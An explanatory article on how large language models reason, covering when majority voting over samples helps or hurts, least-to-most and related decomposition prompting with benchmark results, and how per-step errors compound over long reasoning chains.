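Large falls in accuracy do not seem to be typical. Gui and colleagues computed the effect of going from 9 to 17 votes on SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines. For four configurations of recent reasoning models, accuracy rose by 0.19 to 0.56 points. On 14 sets of stored answers from older models, the change ranged from a loss of 0.22 points to a gain of 3.33. Small average changes can still result from large gains and losses on individual problems that cancel out, and *When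 Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting lowers small models' accuracy on most of the hard science problems in GPQA Diamond.

### Why one accuracy score cannot predict the gain

The benchmark in the 60/40 example has a single-sample accuracy of 67%. Two other imaginary benchmarks could have the same score. On one, the model has a 67% chance of solving each problem, so three votes raise accuracy to 74.5% and more votes move it towards 100%. On the other, the model always solves the same 67% of the problems and always fails on the rest, so voting doesn't change the accuracy.

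In *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, Liu (2026) uses this contrast to show that single-sample accuracy doesn't determine how much voting will help. For questions with two possible answers, he proposes drawing two samples per problem on a test set with known answers to measure how often errors repeat. If pairs with exactly one correct sample are more than twice as common as pairs with none, a vote over three samples must be more accurate than a single sample, whatever the mix of easy and hard problems.

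In the 60/40 example, 34.5% of pairs have one correct sample and 15.75% have none, so the test correctly predicts the rise from 67.0% to 70.4%. But it does not guarantee that larger votes will improve accuracy, which eventually falls to 60% on the same benchmark. In Liu's experiments on two language tasks, a model with lower single-sample accuracy also overtook another after voting.

With two possible answers, adding pairs of votes cannot lower accuracy if, at every distance from one half, problems with *p* above one half are at least as common as problems with *p* below it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this condition a "tendency to competence". It works because the gain formula gives opposite values at equal distances from one half, so an extra pair of votes adds as much accuracy at *p* = 0.6 as it removes at *p* = 0.4. The condition still allows some problems on which the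 vote converges to a wrong answer, so accuracy can keep rising without approaching 100%. The 60/40 benchmark violates the condition because it has problems at 0.4 and none at 0.6.

### Correct answers that the vote does not return

A correct answer can appear among the samples without winning. Coverage counts the fraction of problems on which at least one sample is correct. For a single problem with success probability *p*, the probability of at least one correct answer in *n* samples is

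1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The probability that at least one sample is correct keeps rising towards 1 as samples are added, unless *p* is zero. If each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance that the correct answer appears at least once is 63% in 100 samples and 92% in 256. But if some wrong answer has a probability of 30%, adding samples makes the correct answer less likely to win the vote, and with 256 samples it will almost never win.

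Bay and Yearick measured coverage and vote accuracy on two sets of stored samples. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B was right about 27% of the time with one sample. With 256 samples per problem, coverage reached 88%, but vote accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B was right 77% of the time with one sample. With up to 10,000 samples, coverage reached 100% and vote accuracy 87%. The vote was more accurate than a single sample in both cases, but on 43% of the MATH-500 problems and 13% of the GSM8K problems, the model produced a correct answer that the vote did not select.

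The GSM8K samples come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which tested 128 problems from that benchmark and 128 from MATH. On the MATH problems, going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised Llama-3-8B's coverage from 82.9% to 98.44%. The paper compared three ways of choosing the answer: a plain vote, a separate model trained to score responses, and a vote weighted by those scores. The largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%. This is to be expected for the plain vote, because correct answers are rare on the newly covered problems, and a few rare answers don't change which answer is most common.

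Coverage can overstate what a model is able to solve. On a question with four options, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of choosing the correct one at least once in ten samples. Numerical answers are harder to guess. To check this, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led Llama-3-8B to answers marked correct on GSM8K, and found that the reasoning was valid in 96 of them. They also found that the official key had a wrong answer for one problem, which counts towards Llama-3-8B's perfect coverage because the model matched that answer in some of its samples.

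High coverage leads to useful accuracy only with a verifier, such as a proof checker, that can recognise the correct sample. Without one, a user sees conflicting answers and cannot tell that the rare one is right.

### What the "effective number of samples" measures

Bay and Yearick also calculate an effective number of samples, which is easy to misread as advice on how many votes to take. The formula comes from survey statistics, where interviewing ten members of one household reveals less about a city than interviewing one member of each of ten households. For *n* samples per problem it is

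*n_eff* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The correlation ρ measures how strongly success on one attempt goes with success on another attempt at the same problem, across the benchmark. If θ is the success rate on a randomly chosen problem and *s* is the average of those rates, then

ρ = Var(θ) / [*s*(1 − *s*)]

ρ is larger when the problems differ more in difficulty. As *n* grows, *n_eff* approaches 1/ρ. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, ρ was 0.47, so the limit was 2.1. Ten thousand attempts at one problem therefore give about as much information about the model's benchmark score as single attempts at two different problems.

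In the 60/40 example, ρ is about 0.22, so the limit is about 4.5. The limit exists because sampling one problem endlessly gives only that problem's success rate, which is either 85% or 40%. Getting closer to the benchmark average of 67% requires sampling other problems.

Choosing an answer is a different task. The aim is to find the most common answer to one problem, so every sample of that problem is relevant. Later samples would be redundant if samples of the same problem were still dependent on each other once its difficulty was fixed. Bay and Yearick compared five separate runs on MATH-500 and estimated this dependence at 0.0007, which is practically zero. In the 60/40 example, the vote on an easy problem therefore keeps improving beyond 4.5 samples, from 97.3% with five to 99.7% with eleven. Similarly, a limit of 2.1 for GSM8K is not a reason to stop a vote at two samples.

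For votes, Bay and Yearick propose a separate guide, the effective number of answers:

1 / Σ_a *p*(*a* | *x*)²

The effective number of answers is 5 if five answers are equally likely, and it falls towards 1 as a single answer dominates. On MATH-500 the median was about 13, and they suggest that a vote settles after on the order of that many samples. This can be far off for a single problem because it ignores the margin between the two leading answers. The problem with six errors at 10% has 4.5 effective answers, and its vote is about 99% certain to return the modal answer after 40 samples. The problem with one error at 45% has only 2.7, but its vote still returns a different answer about 29% of the time after 100 samples.

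## How does least-to-most prompting work, and on which tasks did it help?

Least-to-most prompting changes the task the model receives by splitting the problem into parts. One set of examples shows the model how to split the problem, and another shows it how to answer the parts. When a model's most common answer is wrong, sampling more answers and taking a vote doesn't help, so any improvement has to come from changing the task.

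If the model lists *k* intermediate questions *q_1* … *q_k*, and *q_(k+1)* is the original question, each answer is

*a_i* = LM(*C*, *P*, *q_1*, *a_1*, …, *q_(i−1)*, *a_(i−1)*, *q_i*)

Here *C* is the fixed set of worked examples, *P* is the text of the problem and LM is one call to the model. A problem with *k* intermediate questions takes one call for the decomposition and *k* + 1 calls for the answers.

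Zhou and colleagues give an example from DROP in which a passage lists the sizes of several religious groups and the question is how many more Mormons there were than Muslims.

| Call | What the prompt contains | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Five examples of splitting a question; the passage; the question | Two sub-questions: how many Mormons, and how many Muslims? |
| First answer | Three worked examples; the passage; the question about Mormons | 93,000 |
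| Second answer | All of the above row, plus the answer 93,000; the question about Muslims | 12,000 |
| Final answer | All of the above row, plus the answer 12,000; the original question | 93,000 − 12,000 = 81,000 |

The idea is to keep each sub-question about as hard as the examples in the prompt, even when the whole problem is much harder. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from code-davinci-002, the version of GPT-3 also used in the voting experiments. They show how the method affected the performance of models from 2022.

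### Teaching recursion with two examples

The clearest case is a task in which the model joins the last letters of the words in a list, so that "thinking, machine" gives "ge". The prompt has only two examples. One works out "think, machine" from scratch, joining k and e to get "ke". The other, "think, machine, learning", copies "ke" and adds the g of "learning" to get "keg".

Together the examples define a recursive procedure, with a base case for two words and a step that extends any answer by one word. If ℓ(*w*) is the last letter of a word *w*,

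*f*(*w_1*, *w_2*) = ℓ(*w_1*) ℓ(*w_2*)

*f*(*w_1*, …, *w_n*) = *f*(*w_1*, …, *w_(n−1)*) ℓ(*w_n*)

To join the last letters of "mind, emerge, from, neuron", the software prompts the model with the first two words, then the first three, then all four, and the model returns "de", "dem" and "demn". A list of twelve words takes more calls, but each call after the first still adds only one letter. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model also names the letters one by one, but then has to join them all at once.

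Splitting the list takes no judgement, so Zhou and colleagues did not need the model for it. When they tested whether a model could do it, text-davinci-002, another version of GPT-3, split lists of up to 12 words perfectly.

| Method and examples in the prompt | 4 words | 6 words | 8 words | 10 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, same two lists | 84.2 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 31.8 |
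| Chain of thought, two unrelated lists | 89.4 | 75.0 | 51.8 | 39.8 | 33.6 |
| Chain of thought, eight lists | 91.0 | 79.8 | 56.8 | 46.8 | 38.4 |
| Least-to-most, two lists | 94.0 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 74.0 |
| Least-to-most, four lists | 96.0 | 92.0 | 84.6 | 80.2 | 76.6 |

*Accuracy in percent on 500 lists of each length.*

Prompts with only lists and answers scored zero at every list length. Chain of thought did a little better with unrelated examples than with the overlapping ones that suit least-to-most prompting, but it still scored 40 points lower than least-to-most prompting on 12-word lists. Chain of thought still trailed least-to-most prompting when given eight examples, in a prompt more than four times as long.

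Least-to-most prompting and chain of thought differ most in how fast accuracy falls as lists get longer. For least-to-most prompting, accuracy is 94.0% at four words. Multiplying by 0.97 for each extra word gives 88.4%, 83.2%, 78.3% and 73.7% at 6, 8, 10 and 12 words, very close to the measured values. This suggests that the model adds each letter correctly about 97% of the time. For chain of thought with the same examples, accuracy is multiplied by about 0.885 for each extra word. Least-to-most prompting therefore slows the decline but doesn't stop it. If the pattern continued, its accuracy on a list of 50 words would be about 23%.

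Zhou and colleagues also read 20 failures at each of two list lengths. With two examples in the prompt, 19 of the 20 failures at 12 words involved mistakes in joining the letters, and one involved a wrong last letter. In a joining mistake on a shorter list, the model added "w" to "dte" and got "dte" again. At four words, 7 of the 20 failures came from using the recursive step instead of the base case. Given "upper, unexpectedly", the model treated "upper" as a list it had already solved, with the output "er", and ended up with one letter too many. With four examples in the prompt, none of the sampled failures were of this kind.

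The method also depends on the model's ability to reuse earlier answers. The smaller text-curie-001 did not use them and started again with each list. With four examples, the main model scored 96.0% on four-word lists, compared with 19.6% for its predecessor, code-davinci-001.

### SCAN and the role of Python notation

The largest gain came on the length split of SCAN, which tests longer action sequences. Least-to-most prompting scored 99.7%, chain of thought 16.2% and ordinary few-shot prompting 16.7%. Earlier systems built for SCAN had reached 100%, but they learned from more than 15,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues used 8 examples of splitting commands and 14 of translating them.

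SCAN has a small vocabulary with fixed meanings. "Jump left" means turn left and jump, "around" means do that four times, and "thrice" means repeat the result three times. The model splits "jump around left thrice" into "jump left", "jump around left" and the full phrase, then translates them in that order. Each translation after the first adds the effect of one word to an earlier answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting used the same 14 translation examples but had to translate the full phrase at once. Its translation of "run around left thrice" repeated the turn and the run three times instead of twelve, which left out the effect of "around". The prompt contained the information needed, since one example correctly translates "walk around left".

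The full action sequence for "jump around left thrice" has 24 actions. The model didn't have to write them out, because the examples used Python notation:

`("TURN_LEFT" + "JUMP") * 4 * 3`

A script then expanded the expression. Zhou and colleagues chose the notation to fit the prompts into the models' input limit, usually about 2,000 tokens. The notation also makes the task easier by shortening the outputs, since long outputs are part of why the length split is hard. But it can't explain the gap between the methods, because the other prompts used it too.

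To show that the script was not essential, the researchers had the model expand 1,000 of its own expressions, using a prompt that numbered the repetitions. It got 99.7% right, which implies a combined accuracy of about 99.4%. The model still wrote the compact expression first, so the test doesn't show how well it would do if it had to write every action from the start.

The main model made only 13 errors on the test set, none of them in splitting a command. In six it miscounted repetitions, for example by producing nine instead of twelve for four repetitions done "thrice". In the other seven it treated "after" as "and", which put the actions in the wrong order. The older code-davinci-001 scored 60.7%, and 7 of its 20 sampled failures included a faulty split, such as leaving out the step "run around left" before "run around left twice".

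A follow-up, *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (2022), applied a variant called dynamic least-to-most prompting to a harder benchmark for turning ordinary sentences into formal representations. This variant achieved the best results at the time with about 1% of the training data used by conventional methods.

### Questions about a passage

On the numerical questions in DROP, Zhou and colleagues reported football questions separately from the rest and tested three models:

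| Model | Other questions | Football questions |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 74.77 → 82.45 | 59.56 → 73.42 |
| text-davinci-002 | 60.8 → 74.2 | 57.4 → 63.4 |
| A 540-billion-parameter model | 63.84 → 79.24 | 67.35 → 69.98 |

*Accuracy in percent: chain of thought → least-to-most prompting.*

They suggest that the method helped because most DROP questions are trivial to split. Many ask for the difference or sum of two numbers, so each sub-question can ask for one of them. Looking up one number at a time can prevent mix-ups. On the question about Mormons and Muslims, the model using chain-of-thought prompting subtracted 25,000, the number of Jewish adherents in the passage, instead of 12,000, the number of Muslims.

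Decomposition may not explain all of the gain. In the worked examples for least-to-most prompting, the answers to the sub-questions often quote the relevant words of the passage before giving a number, while the chain-of-thought examples mostly paraphrase the passage. Some of the gain could come from this quoting, which can be done without sub-questions. The least-to-most prompts also contained more examples in total.

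Of 20 sampled failures on DROP, 13 came from a wrong answer to a sub-question, 4 from a bad decomposition, and 3 from a wrong answer in the benchmark itself. In one of the bad decompositions, the only sub-question was the original question reworded.

A correct final answer can also rest on a poor sub-answer. When asked when Christian Widers married James Peele, the model quoted a sentence about her work as a nurse and her later remarriage, which contains no date, and then gave the correct year, 1580. A reader who checked only whether each sub-answer came with a quotation would have missed the problem.

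### Word problems, where the split is the hard part

The gain on GSM8K was small and depended on the number of steps in the expected solution:

| Steps | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.68 | 74.53 |
| 3 | 67.29 | 68.91 |
| 4 | 59.39 | 59.73 |
| 5 or more | 39.07 | 45.23 |
| All problems | 60.87 | 62.39 |

*Accuracy in percent.*

Both prompts contained the same single example, a two-step problem about apples. A new two-step problem has as many steps as the example, so a model using chain of thought can follow the pattern directly, and listing sub-questions first slightly lowered accuracy. Problems with five or more steps are much longer than the example, and listing sub-questions first raised accuracy on them by about 6 points.

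This version was also simpler than the one described above. The model wrote its sub-questions and their answers in a single output, then gave the final answer in a second call. The experiment therefore tests whether listing the sub-questions before answering them helps, but provides little evidence on whether answering them in separate calls does.

Zhou and colleagues also tried the full two-stage procedure on GSM8K, with seven examples of decomposition and four of solving. It scored 68.01%, compared with 68.61% for chain of thought with the same four solved problems, so the advantage disappeared. They point out that most test problems now needed no more steps than the examples did.

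An error in an earlier version of the paper shows how much such comparisons can depend on a single example. One of the four chain-of-thought examples stopped a step early and gave 17 as the answer instead of 3. With that mistake, chain of thought scored 62.77%, and least-to-most prompting would have appeared about 5 points better. Correcting the example changed the chain-of-thought score by almost four times the 1.5-point gain in the table.

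The researchers found that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem that least-to-most prompting had missed if a person wrote the decomposition, though they give no exact count. This suggests that the model could usually handle the individual steps but had trouble choosing them. It doesn't show that better prompting would help, because, as the researchers acknowledge, someone who can split a word problem into easy parts has more or less solved it already.

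This also explains why the gains varied so much between tasks. A list of words can be split mechanically, and a SCAN command almost as easily, because its grammar fixes the order. In a word problem, it is often unclear from the wording which quantity to work out first. A long problem gives chain of thought more chances to go wrong, but splitting it into shorter steps helps only if the model finds the right steps.

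Decomposition prompts don't transfer well either. Zhou and colleagues report that examples of splitting arithmetic problems don't teach a model to split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which depends on when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. Each new kind of problem may need new examples, and even within one kind, the model may not learn to split the harder cases.

### Other ways to split a problem

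Plan-and-solve prompting removes the examples and separate calls used in least-to-most prompting. In *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) told the model to understand the problem, devise a plan and carry it out, all in one output. With text-davinci-003, this prompt scored 58.2% on GSM8K, compared with 56.4% for the instruction to think step by step. A longer version, which also told the model to extract the relevant numbers and calculate carefully, scored 59.3%.

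In an error analysis of 100 GSM8K problems, the longer plan-and-solve instruction reduced missing-step errors from 12 to 7 and calculation errors from 7 to 5, but errors from misunderstanding the problem stayed at 27. Voting improved accuracy much more than planning did. In a separate comparison, a vote over 10 samples raised the accuracy of the longer instruction from 58.7% to 73.7%, while the same vote with the step-by-step instruction reached 70.7%. Newer work such as *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (2025) still uses plan-and-solve prompts as a baseline.

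Self-ask, introduced by Press and colleagues in 2022, has the model write follow-up questions and answer them one at a time. It addresses what they called the compositionality gap, the share of cases in which a model answers both parts of a two-part question correctly but fails on the whole. For example, a model might correctly name a book's author and, when asked separately, give that author's birth year, but get the year wrong when asked directly when the book's author was born. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) confirmed the gap in newer models, using prompts that asked for the answer without intermediate steps.

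Least-to-most prompting fixes its list of sub-questions before answering any of them, which is a disadvantage when a later question depends on an earlier answer. *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (Dua, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed successive prompting, in which the model writes each sub-question after seeing the previous answers. To find out who kicked the longest field goal in the first half of a football game, the model first lists the field goals, then picks the longest, 42 yards, and then asks who kicked the 42-yard goal.

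On DROP, the open six-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 31.9 F1 with successive prompting and 27.6 with chain of thought. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match the correct one. About 2 points of the 4.3-point difference came from using a calculator for the arithmetic. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, 40% came from a mistake in answering a sub-question and 30% from asking the wrong next question.

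Dua and colleagues also consider how finely to split a problem. If a model can answer a sub-question directly, splitting it further only adds calls. The right level of detail therefore depends on the model, and they expected that newer models might not need to split some of the paper's questions at all.

Decomposed prompting goes further by giving each type of sub-task its own prompt or tool. Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, compare it to a program that calls functions from a library. The model uses one prompt to choose the next sub-task and others to carry out tasks such as splitting a phrase into words or finding a letter. A search engine can retrieve documents the model needs. A sub-task can also call the whole procedure again. To reverse a long list, for example, the system splits it in half, reverses each half the same way and joins the results in the opposite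 order.

On a harder version of the letter task, which used letters from other positions in each word, this approach stayed close to 100% accuracy as the lists grew longer and outperformed both chain of thought and an adapted least-to-most prompt. A specialised prompt has room for more examples of the one operation that is difficult for the model than a prompt for the whole task does.

Khot and colleagues also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 36% to 50.6% by using a second prompt to extract the final answer from a chain of thought, instead of a program that searched for "answer is". This gain had little to do with reasoning, but it was larger than any difference Zhou and colleagues measured between chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting on the same benchmark.

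## Why does breaking a problem into sub-questions sometimes fail?

Breaking a problem into sub-questions can fail because the model asks the wrong sub-questions, answers one of them wrongly, lacks a fact it needs to answer one, or loses information between one and the next. These failures require different remedies, and final answers alone don't show which one occurred.

### An example of each failure

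Breaking a problem into the wrong sub-questions can lead to a wrong final answer even when every sub-answer is correct. Cai, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Think Big, Search Small*, describe a system in which one model plans and another searches Wikipedia. In one example, the system had to identify the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. A small planner generated a sub-question about his mother instead of his father. The search model correctly found Anne Livingstone, the planner then generated a sub-question about her parents, and the system answered Helenor Hay. With a larger planner and the same search model, the system found Hugh's father, then his father's mother, and correctly answered Margaret Montgomerie.

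In other cases the sub-questions are right, but an early answer is wrong and later steps rely on it. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The question was when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born. The model named Keith Parkinson instead of Larry Elmore, then gave a 1958 birth date for Parkinson. When it answered the original question directly, it gave the correct date, 5 August 1948.

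The method can also fail because the model doesn't know a fact it needs. Asked about the father of the father of Anwer Ali, the same model answered "Unknown" to the first sub-question, so there was no name to use in the second. When asked directly, it answered "the grandfather of Anwer Ali", which only restates the question.

Sub-questions can lose context when software sends each one to the model separately. If the second sub-question about the cover artist were "When was that person born?", the prompt would not identify the person. The checking instructions in *SteerSearch* (2026) rule out such wording. The sub-questions can also omit a condition from the original question, so *Hi-Q* (2026) has a model recombine them and check that they cover every condition. Least-to-most prompting keeps the problem and earlier answers in the prompt, which avoids the missing name but makes the prompt longer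 with every step.

### How small error rates add up

Let *p* be the per-step success rate, the probability that a model gets one step right when all earlier steps are right. The probability of getting the first two steps right is *p* × *p*, and each further step multiplies the result by *p* again. If the rate is the same at every step, the model never corrects a mistake and the final answer needs every step, then

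P(correct final answer after *s* steps) = *p*^*s*

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) derives the same law for independent errors and shows that, with an error rate of ε = 1 − *p* per step, the chance of success over *s* steps is at most e^(−ε*s*). For a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this bound is 36.8%, and the exact value, 0.99^100, is 36.6%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a model can take before its success rate falls to a chosen level *r*. The number of steps is ln(*r*) / ln(*p*).

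| Per-step success rate | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Steps until success drops below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 693 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets the model complete about ten times as many steps before it makes a mistake. On a task of one or two steps, the same improvement would barely be noticeable.

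The steady decline in Zhou and colleagues' last-letter scores allows a test of the formula. They published no per-step rate, but a list of *n* words takes *n* − 1 answering calls, so the implied rate is the (*n* − 1)th root of the score:

| Words in the list | Answering calls | Zhou and colleagues' score | Implied success rate per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| 6 | 5 | 88.4% | 97.6% |
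| 8 | 7 | 83.0% | 97.4% |
| 10 | 9 | 76.4% | 97.1% |
| 12 | 11 | 74.0% | 97.3% |

The implied success rate per call stays between 97% and 98%, and with 500 lists of each length, the slight decline could be chance. A constant rate therefore describes this task well. At 97.3% per call, the model would be more likely to fail than to succeed after about 25 calls.

The formula also shows when splitting is worthwhile. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time in one go, splitting it into four steps helps only if each step succeeds more than 94.6% of the time, the fourth root of 80%. Li, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue in *D²F-ReAG* that systems with a fixed way of decomposing split easy questions too much and hard ones too little. Their system first attempts the whole question and splits it only if a judging model gives the attempt a low score. On 1,000 questions that link facts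 from several Wikipedia articles, it answered 70.3% correctly, compared with 65.3% for a system that always decomposed. Its accuracy was 71.9% on the roughly two thirds of questions it left whole and 67.3% on those it split, but this gap is weak evidence about the effect of splitting, since the system split the questions it was already struggling with.

### How much depends on the planner

Cai and colleagues measured planning and execution separately, using the search system that failed in the example of the earl's grandmother. The planner writes the sub-questions, reads the results and decides when to stop. Each sub-question goes to a search model that receives no other input and returns a short report. A third model, the same in every test, writes the final answer. The test set had 3,869 questions from five benchmarks, and the score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference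 answer.

| Planner | Search model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 27.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-1.7B | 32.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-14B | 36.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.77 |

Replacing the smallest planner with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest model in the comparison, added 11.3 points. Then using the same model for search added only 2.6 more. Cai and colleagues conclude that decomposition is the bottleneck and that even the best execution cannot make up for a flawed plan.

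The middle rows limit that conclusion. Enlarging the planner from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters added 4.4 points, and enlarging the search model by the same amount added another 4.3. Planning clearly mattered more only with the larger planners. A strong planner may also do more than split the question better, because it knows more facts and can use them when it writes its queries.

Part of the small search model's weakness was that it rarely searched a second time, which training could correct. It did so in only 11 of 6,348 cases, while a much stronger model did so 40% of the time. After training on selected examples that included useful second searches, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 41.81 under the strong planner, level with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the same role.

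On DROP, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues found more wrong sub-answers than bad decompositions, but most of those questions were trivial to split. Which failure is more common depends on the task as well as the model.

### Correct sub-questions don't supply missing facts

Madhwal and colleagues removed planning errors from the experiment by preparing decompositions for 1,433 questions from six benchmarks and checking each one by hand. Nine models then answered the questions from memory, without a search tool, in three ways: directly, with all the sub-questions in one prompt, or with a separate call for each sub-question. The table shows five of the models.

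| Model | Direct answer | All sub-questions in one prompt | One call per sub-question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16.9 | 26.8 | 24.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 40.2 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9 | 62.0 | 61.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.0 | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6 | 72.9 | 69.0 |

*Average accuracy in percent, counting each of the six benchmarks equally.*

The two smaller models gained about 7 to 12 points. They may have known the separate facts but failed to combine them when answering directly. Part of the gain could also come from writing any intermediate steps, because the comparison was with answers given without a chain of thought. The three strongest models gained almost nothing from the single prompt and lost about 3 to 4 points with separate calls.

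GPT-5.1 scored almost 4 points lower when it received each sub-question in a separate call than when it received the full list in one prompt. Lost context may explain the drop, since each call contained only its own sub-question. But the prompt with the full list also included a few worked examples, which may have contributed to the difference. Separate contexts can also help. In Cai and colleagues' search experiments, dividing the work between a planner and a search model with separate contexts beat a single agent by 4.5 to 8.6 points, even when the same model filled both roles.

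GPT-5.1 often gave one answer when asked directly and a different one when it worked through a list of sub-questions. In 67% of those disagreements, both answers were wrong. Only the sub-question answer was right in 15%, and only the direct answer in 18%, so switching to the sub-question answer would not have helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures were almost the same. Madhwal and colleagues attribute the cases where both answers were wrong to missing knowledge, which a better arrangement of questions can't supply.

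The disagreement was still useful as a reason to reply "I don't know". With GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, the hardest benchmark for that model, this rule caught 59% of the wrong direct answers, and 75% of the answers it rejected were wrong. Given the model's direct accuracy of 53.9%, these figures imply that it would answer about 64% of the questions and get about 70% of those right. For Llama-3.3-70B on Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, the rule caught 90% of the wrong answers, compared with 37% when the researchers asked the model whether it was sure.

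The disagreement rule can't detect a mistake that the model makes both ways. GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer twice on the CRAG benchmark, so disagreement caught only 40% of its errors. Asking the model whether it was sure worked better. The method also needs a good decomposition. Human checkers accepted 103 of the 120 decompositions that Qwen2.5-72B wrote for itself.

### Do errors strike independently?

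The *p*^*s* formula assumes that a mistake leaves the difficulty of later steps unchanged. Sinha and colleagues tested this assumption with a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number to each word in a set. At every turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers score each addition separately, so an addition can count as correct even if the total was already wrong.

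Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step but had less than a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. If its accuracy per turn were constant, it would have to be below about 95.5% to produce that result, so the model must have become less accurate along the way. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Very large models stayed nearly perfect after an error-free record but also got worse after a faulty one. So in models without trained reasoning, one mistake makes the next more likely, and the formula, which assumes constant accuracy, is too optimistic.

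Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show this effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training rewards task success more than continuing a pattern, and that these models work out each turn afresh because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation history.

A wrong value can also persist even when the model makes no new mistakes. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, process and number 400 records in a row. The counter was never wrong in 20 undisturbed runs (8,000 steps). When Serval added 10 to the counter once, the model went on counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. A reminder of the true count before each message corrected the counter within two steps in all 20 runs. The model could add 1 correctly,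 but it took the starting value from its own earlier output.

In the same experiment, lengthening the prompt with a block of irrelevant text before each record made the counter fail in every run, even though the previous number was still in the prompt. Keeping earlier answers available therefore does not guarantee that the model will use them correctly.

Steps may also differ in difficulty. In Serval's runs, the error rate for recognising a repeated record rose from 0.2% to 1.1% per step after step 200. Much of that rise came from repeats of records seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, which could occur only late in a run. The model didn't get worse at recognising repeats at short distances.

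Sometimes accuracy drops too abruptly for a constant error rate per step to explain. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-4o Mini on algebra problems with 1 to 12 dependent steps and found that it solved every problem of up to four steps and none with five or more. The paper attributes this to compounding errors and gives 5% per step as an illustration, but at that rate the model would still solve 54% of 12-step problems. A limit on how many dependencies the model can handle fits the result better.

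DeepSeek-R1 had a far lower error rate on a task that requires following chains of stated equivalences. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the rate rose from about 0.04% at a depth of three to 0.78% at seven. Reasoning training had made errors rare, but the rate at seven was still well above the roughly 0.09% expected from a constant error rate per step.

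### Where errors begin and whether models recover

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, looked for the point where reasoning first goes wrong. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model competition mathematics problems, and a stronger model labelled each segment of its reasoning chains as valid or invalid, with human checks. More than 85% of the shifts from valid to invalid came in the first 30% of the chain.

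Early first errors alone don't rule out a constant error rate. In a chain of 100 steps with a 6% error rate, about 85% of first errors would also fall in the first 30 steps. But such a chain would contain six errors on average, whereas 43.5% of the failed chains that Zhu and colleagues examined had exactly one invalid segment. A single early mistake often led to failure, with the model then reasoning consistently from a false premise. Failed chains were also much longer than successful ones, which makes the mistake look earlier as a fraction of the chain.

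When the researchers sampled new continuations from the last valid segment of each failed chain, more than 20% of the chains reached a correct answer at least once. Those failures came from an unlucky choice, an error that voting on individual steps might remove.

In other experiments, researchers inserted the mistake themselves. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the start of a GSM8K solution with one false equation, such as 9 × 4 = 15, and had them finish it. Small models lost 50–60% in accuracy, but the loss shrank steeply as models got larger. The larger models evidently did not always rely on the earlier step.

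von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, altered the models' own chains. They took problems that nine open-weight reasoning models had all solved, cut each chain at one of five points, inserted a faulty step, an invented fact or irrelevant text, and let the model continue. In most cases at least five of eight continuations still reached the correct answer. Early insertions did more damage, and recovery could more than triple the length of the chain. These results probably flatter the models, which faced only problems they could already solve and errors that another model had written.

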